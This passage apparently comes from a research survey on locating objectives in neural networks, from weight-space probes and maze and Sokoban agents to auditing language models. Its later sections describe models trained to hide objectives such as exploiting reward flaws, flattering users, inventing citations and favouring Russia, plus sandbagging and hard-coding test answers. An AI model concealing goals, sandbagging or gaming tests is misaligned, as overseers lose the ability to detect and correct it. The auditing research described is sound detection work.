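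A better argument in their paper, which does not depend on this experiment, is that an observer can always ask about a more specific goal. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. Most experiments avoid this problem by fixing a short list of candidate goals in advance.

### Probes that can read a task from the weights

Other researchers have read tasks from raw weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) took an image classifier with 1.2 million weights, reset about 400,000 of them, and trained the network to recognise one category out of 1,000. Atkinson repeated this for 60,000 networks, then trained a transformer to name the category from the new weights. The correct category was among the transformer's top ten predictions 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

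The transformer probe was overfitting, so Atkinson added up to 400 copies of each network with the hidden units reordered, so that the probe would learn to ignore their order. Accuracy rose to 86% for the ten best guesses and 71% for the first. For networks trained to recognise two categories, the ten best guesses included at least one of the two 56% of the time, but both only 8% of the time.

A correct guess does not show that the probe has detected what the network does. Atkinson also scrambled the units of one layer without moving their weights to match, which should destroy the network's behaviour. The probe still did much better than chance, though its accuracy fell as more layers were scrambled, so it relied partly on statistics of the weights that survive scrambling, such as their typical size.

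Probes may also need many examples. In a smaller experiment, Atkinson trained recurrent networks with 5,000 parameters to accept either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of a's. The probe's mean squared error fell from 0.72 after training the probe on 60,000 networks to 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. Rajcic and Søgaard used different networks, so these numbers do not carry over directly, but their failure after 1,000 examples is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

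Researchers can build a probe that respects the symmetry instead of adding reordered copies. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) studied models that take the weights of a fully connected network as input and treat reordered copies alike. They proved that, over any closed and bounded set of weights, these models can approximate every continuous property of the computed function as closely as desired. If no two units in a hidden layer share a bias, the models can also approximate every continuous property of the weights that does not depend on the order of the units, including properties that the function does not determine.

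The first result applies to behavioural objectives, and the second applies to many represented ones, provided the objective can be expressed as a continuous function of the weights. Both results show that a suitable model exists, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. Training also requires correctly labelled networks.

For a behavioural objective, a simpler way to remove the symmetries is to run every network on the same fixed inputs and give the probe the outputs. In the example above, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output at x = 1, so the probe does not have to learn that they are equivalent. But this method discards everything the weights reveal about the mechanism and misses any behaviour that the chosen inputs do not trigger. Atkinson gives the second problem as a reason to keep working on weights, because methods that depend on a dataset can overlook behaviour that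 occurs only under a rare combination of conditions.

### A network that looks for cheese

Researchers have mostly looked for an agent's objective in its activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent with 3.5 million parameters from earlier work on goal misgeneralisation. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers knew which reward had trained the agent, but had no independent answer against which to check their conclusions about what it was pursuing.

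*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* first tests a trained agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the number of steps to the cheese. The paper concludes that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

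They then looked for a represented objective. About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of the channels, the strongest activations followed the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

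Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. On smaller mazes without cheese, the agent's average probability per step of following the path to a chosen square was 0.65 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

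Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, but the edits do not show whether the channels encode a goal or a belief about where the cheese is. An agent that wanted cheese but was wrong about its location would also walk to the wrong square, like the robot whose edited map showed the charger in the hall. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate something it often approaches, but it does not identify a component that assigns value to cheese.

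### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner or model of the game. They trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. They took the correct answers from the agent's subsequent moves.

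The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving. To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. They then added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to make it choose the long one. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

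| Layer | Agent took the long route, probe vectors | Agent took the long route, random vectors | Box took the long route, probe vectors | Box took the long route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Behaviour alone could mislead an observer of such an agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network has an internal plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Someone who inferred a reward function from its moves might conclude that it is rewarded for walking in circles, although it loses 0.1 points with each step.

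*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) later extended the study of this network from its activations to its weights. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square of the board. The paper identified 59 "path channels", in which a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels in this way reduced it by 41.3%.

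The network's first two layers have no activation function between them, so the coordinates of the numbers passed between them are arbitrary. This redundancy makes the weights of either layer alone hard to interpret. The researchers therefore multiplied the two layers' matrices with the next one, which gives the same product whichever coordinates training produced. The product had a clear pattern of weights that start a path beside each box and each target.

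Other weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along a path until the path disappears. When two paths compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starts. They also used the explanation to predict the effect of changing the weights. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

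The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and interpret the numbers in the path channels as something like a value function, which estimates how good each move is. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers do not shrink as a path gets longer. The agent still tends to take short paths, because they are the first to join a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

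The evidence for a search process is strong, since it comes from the weights, interventions and several networks. The claim about the objective depends more on how one describes the mechanism. One could say that the network's objective is to reach the targets and its search method happens to favour short paths, or that the search method is how the network represents a preference for short paths. Both descriptions fit, and knowing the mechanism is enough to predict when the agent will take a long path. Someone who inferred a penalty for each step from the agent's usual behaviour would get those cases wrong.

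### Trying to change a toy agent's goal

The Sokoban network always has the same kind of goal, so nobody can test whether its planner would work for a different kind. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect an agent that faces many tasks. The agent is a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters.

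The first attempt trained linear probes on the agent's activations. The probes could predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would collect, but probes given only the game screen did equally well. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue a different goal. The author concludes that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. A network might represent a goal that an observer could also guess from the screen, so the comparison with the screen cannot establish the absence of goals. The failed interventions are stronger evidence, although they rule out only goals encoded along the directions the probes found.

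The second attempt used weights. The author trained copies of the agent on new rewards, for example for killing cows or making torches, and penalised large changes to the weights. Copying only the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of them (0.01% to 1% of the total), into the original agent was enough to make it score as well as the retrained copy. When the author repeated the retraining with different random seeds, many of the same weights changed.

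This resembles the earlier proposal to define a goal as the smallest set of parameters one must change to redirect a system. However, the copied weights include what the retraining added, and the experiment does not show that they held the agent's original goal. The author thinks the copied weights strengthen particular reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and found no general planner that could be given an arbitrary goal.

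### A language model that knows where to go

Any goal in these agents had to come from training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, its goal in the prompt. It had to reach a marked square on a grid presented as text. The researchers therefore knew the assigned goal and compared the model's moves with the best possible ones.

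The model chose good moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It also collected a key and opened a door whenever that was the only way to reach the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. So the assigned goal does not fully describe the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of its training.

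They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A non-linear probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The non-linear probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been sensible if the decoded map were correct, so some failures may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal. However, some mistaken moves would fit a slightly inaccurate map by chance, and the model's moves overall fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%).

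The probes also predicted the model's next move with 41.5% accuracy from activations before it reasoned and 66.5% from activations afterward. The earlier activations were more informative for sequences of five or more moves, but the best probe predicted all five correctly only 7.3% of the time. Replacing activations at a single layer with those for a grid with a different goal or starting point had no effect on the tokens the probes had used. Replacing them at all layers changed the model's moves, but only at certain tokens. The study therefore shows that the activations contain information about the goal, but not whether the model uses the representations that the probes found.

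### Hidden behaviours as test cases

Researchers can also train a language model to have an unusual objective and test whether investigators who don't know the objective can find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In another game, investigators with only black-box access could not reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The first game had too few teams to measure how much access to weights or training data helps, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

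AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described a fictional AI model called PRISM-4 as having it. They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in total. The stronger method, KTO, penalises confessions as well as rewarding answers that avoid them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO.

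The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Some black-box tools change how the model receives its prompt. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion removes the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second AI model writes many varied prompts for the tool.

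| Extra tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without scaffolding, the three prompting tools made almost no difference. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made results slightly worse on models trained with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

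Which tools helped depended on the model. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs when it could just chat with the model, but in eight when it had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, because features related to regulation gave it a clue. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped with that one, but scaffolded user sampling made the model write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated different users.

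The best black-box tools therefore beat the white-box tools in this test. Anyone with a model's weights can run the model and use every black-box tool, so this result does not show that a model's outputs contain more information than its weights. The test measured what one agent could do with each tool in a limited investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might make better use of such evidence.

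The definition of success also limits what the scores mean. An attempt can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. This is convenient for comparing tools, but a real auditor would not know which guess was right. Another limit is that the guesses concern behaviour. One planted behaviour is described with the words "secretly wants" users to become attached, but a guess that the model encourages attachment can match it without any evidence that the model wants anything.

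### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An investigator who also has the model from before the extra training can look for what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the extra training and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this average difference into words, or added it to the activations while the model generated text, the result often revealed the subject of the training. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and requested a joke about a barista, its response mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

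The experiment used 33 models with known training data, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. An AI agent investigated each model, and another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general subject.

| Evidence available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
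|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

White-box access was clearly better here, unlike in AuditBench, but the agent had the unusual advantage of seeing exactly what the extra training had changed. AuditBench's white-box tools examined the trained model instead.

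Subtracting activations works only if the two models use the same coordinates. Suppose the original model has activations (1, 0) on some text and the retrained one has (1, 0.1). The difference, (0, 0.1), shows what training added. If someone rotated the retrained model's internal vectors by 90 degrees and adjusted its weights to compensate, the model would still compute the same function, but its activations would become (−0.1, 1) and the difference would be (−1.1, 1). Nearly all of that difference would come from the rotation. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and does not normally rotate the internal vectors, so the comparison is meaningful. For two models trained from different random starts, an investigator would first have to find a common set of coordinates.

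*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original weight matrices of the AuditBench models from the new ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. This makes the hidden behaviours much easier to find in models trained on documents, but helps little with those trained on conversations. A black-box method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' word probabilities does equally well. It can also work without the original model, by using a version with a safety prompt for comparison. The AuditBench models may suit the weight method especially well, because the training that planted the behaviours could only add a matrix of rank 64 or less to each weight matrix.

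### From planted objectives to learned ones

Planted objectives make good tests because investigators can check their answers, but the planting may also make the objectives easier to find. Minder and colleagues think their models overfitted to a single subject shared by all the training examples. When they removed the direction that revealed this subject, the models got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text with the training examples weakened the traces. When the mix contained equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

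An objective that a model acquired gradually during training would be even harder to find. The only earlier versions without it may be ones that can do very little, and there may be no document that states the correct answer. A method's success rate on planted behaviours is therefore not an estimate of its success rate on natural ones. The Sokoban work comes closest to a test on a natural objective, since nobody planted the planner. The researchers used their explanation to predict what would happen when they changed the weights, because they had no known correct answer to check it against.

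Even when we know a model's training completely, finding the planted behaviour also leaves more than one possible description of the model. Half of the AuditBench models were trained on documents about PRISM-4, and a system prompt identified them as PRISM-4 during testing. A model that favours Russia's interests in policy discussions might have acquired that preference, or it might be playing the part of PRISM-4 as the documents describe it. An auditor who reports the preference succeeds in either case. Giving the model another name and asking the same policy questions would help distinguish the two possibilities.
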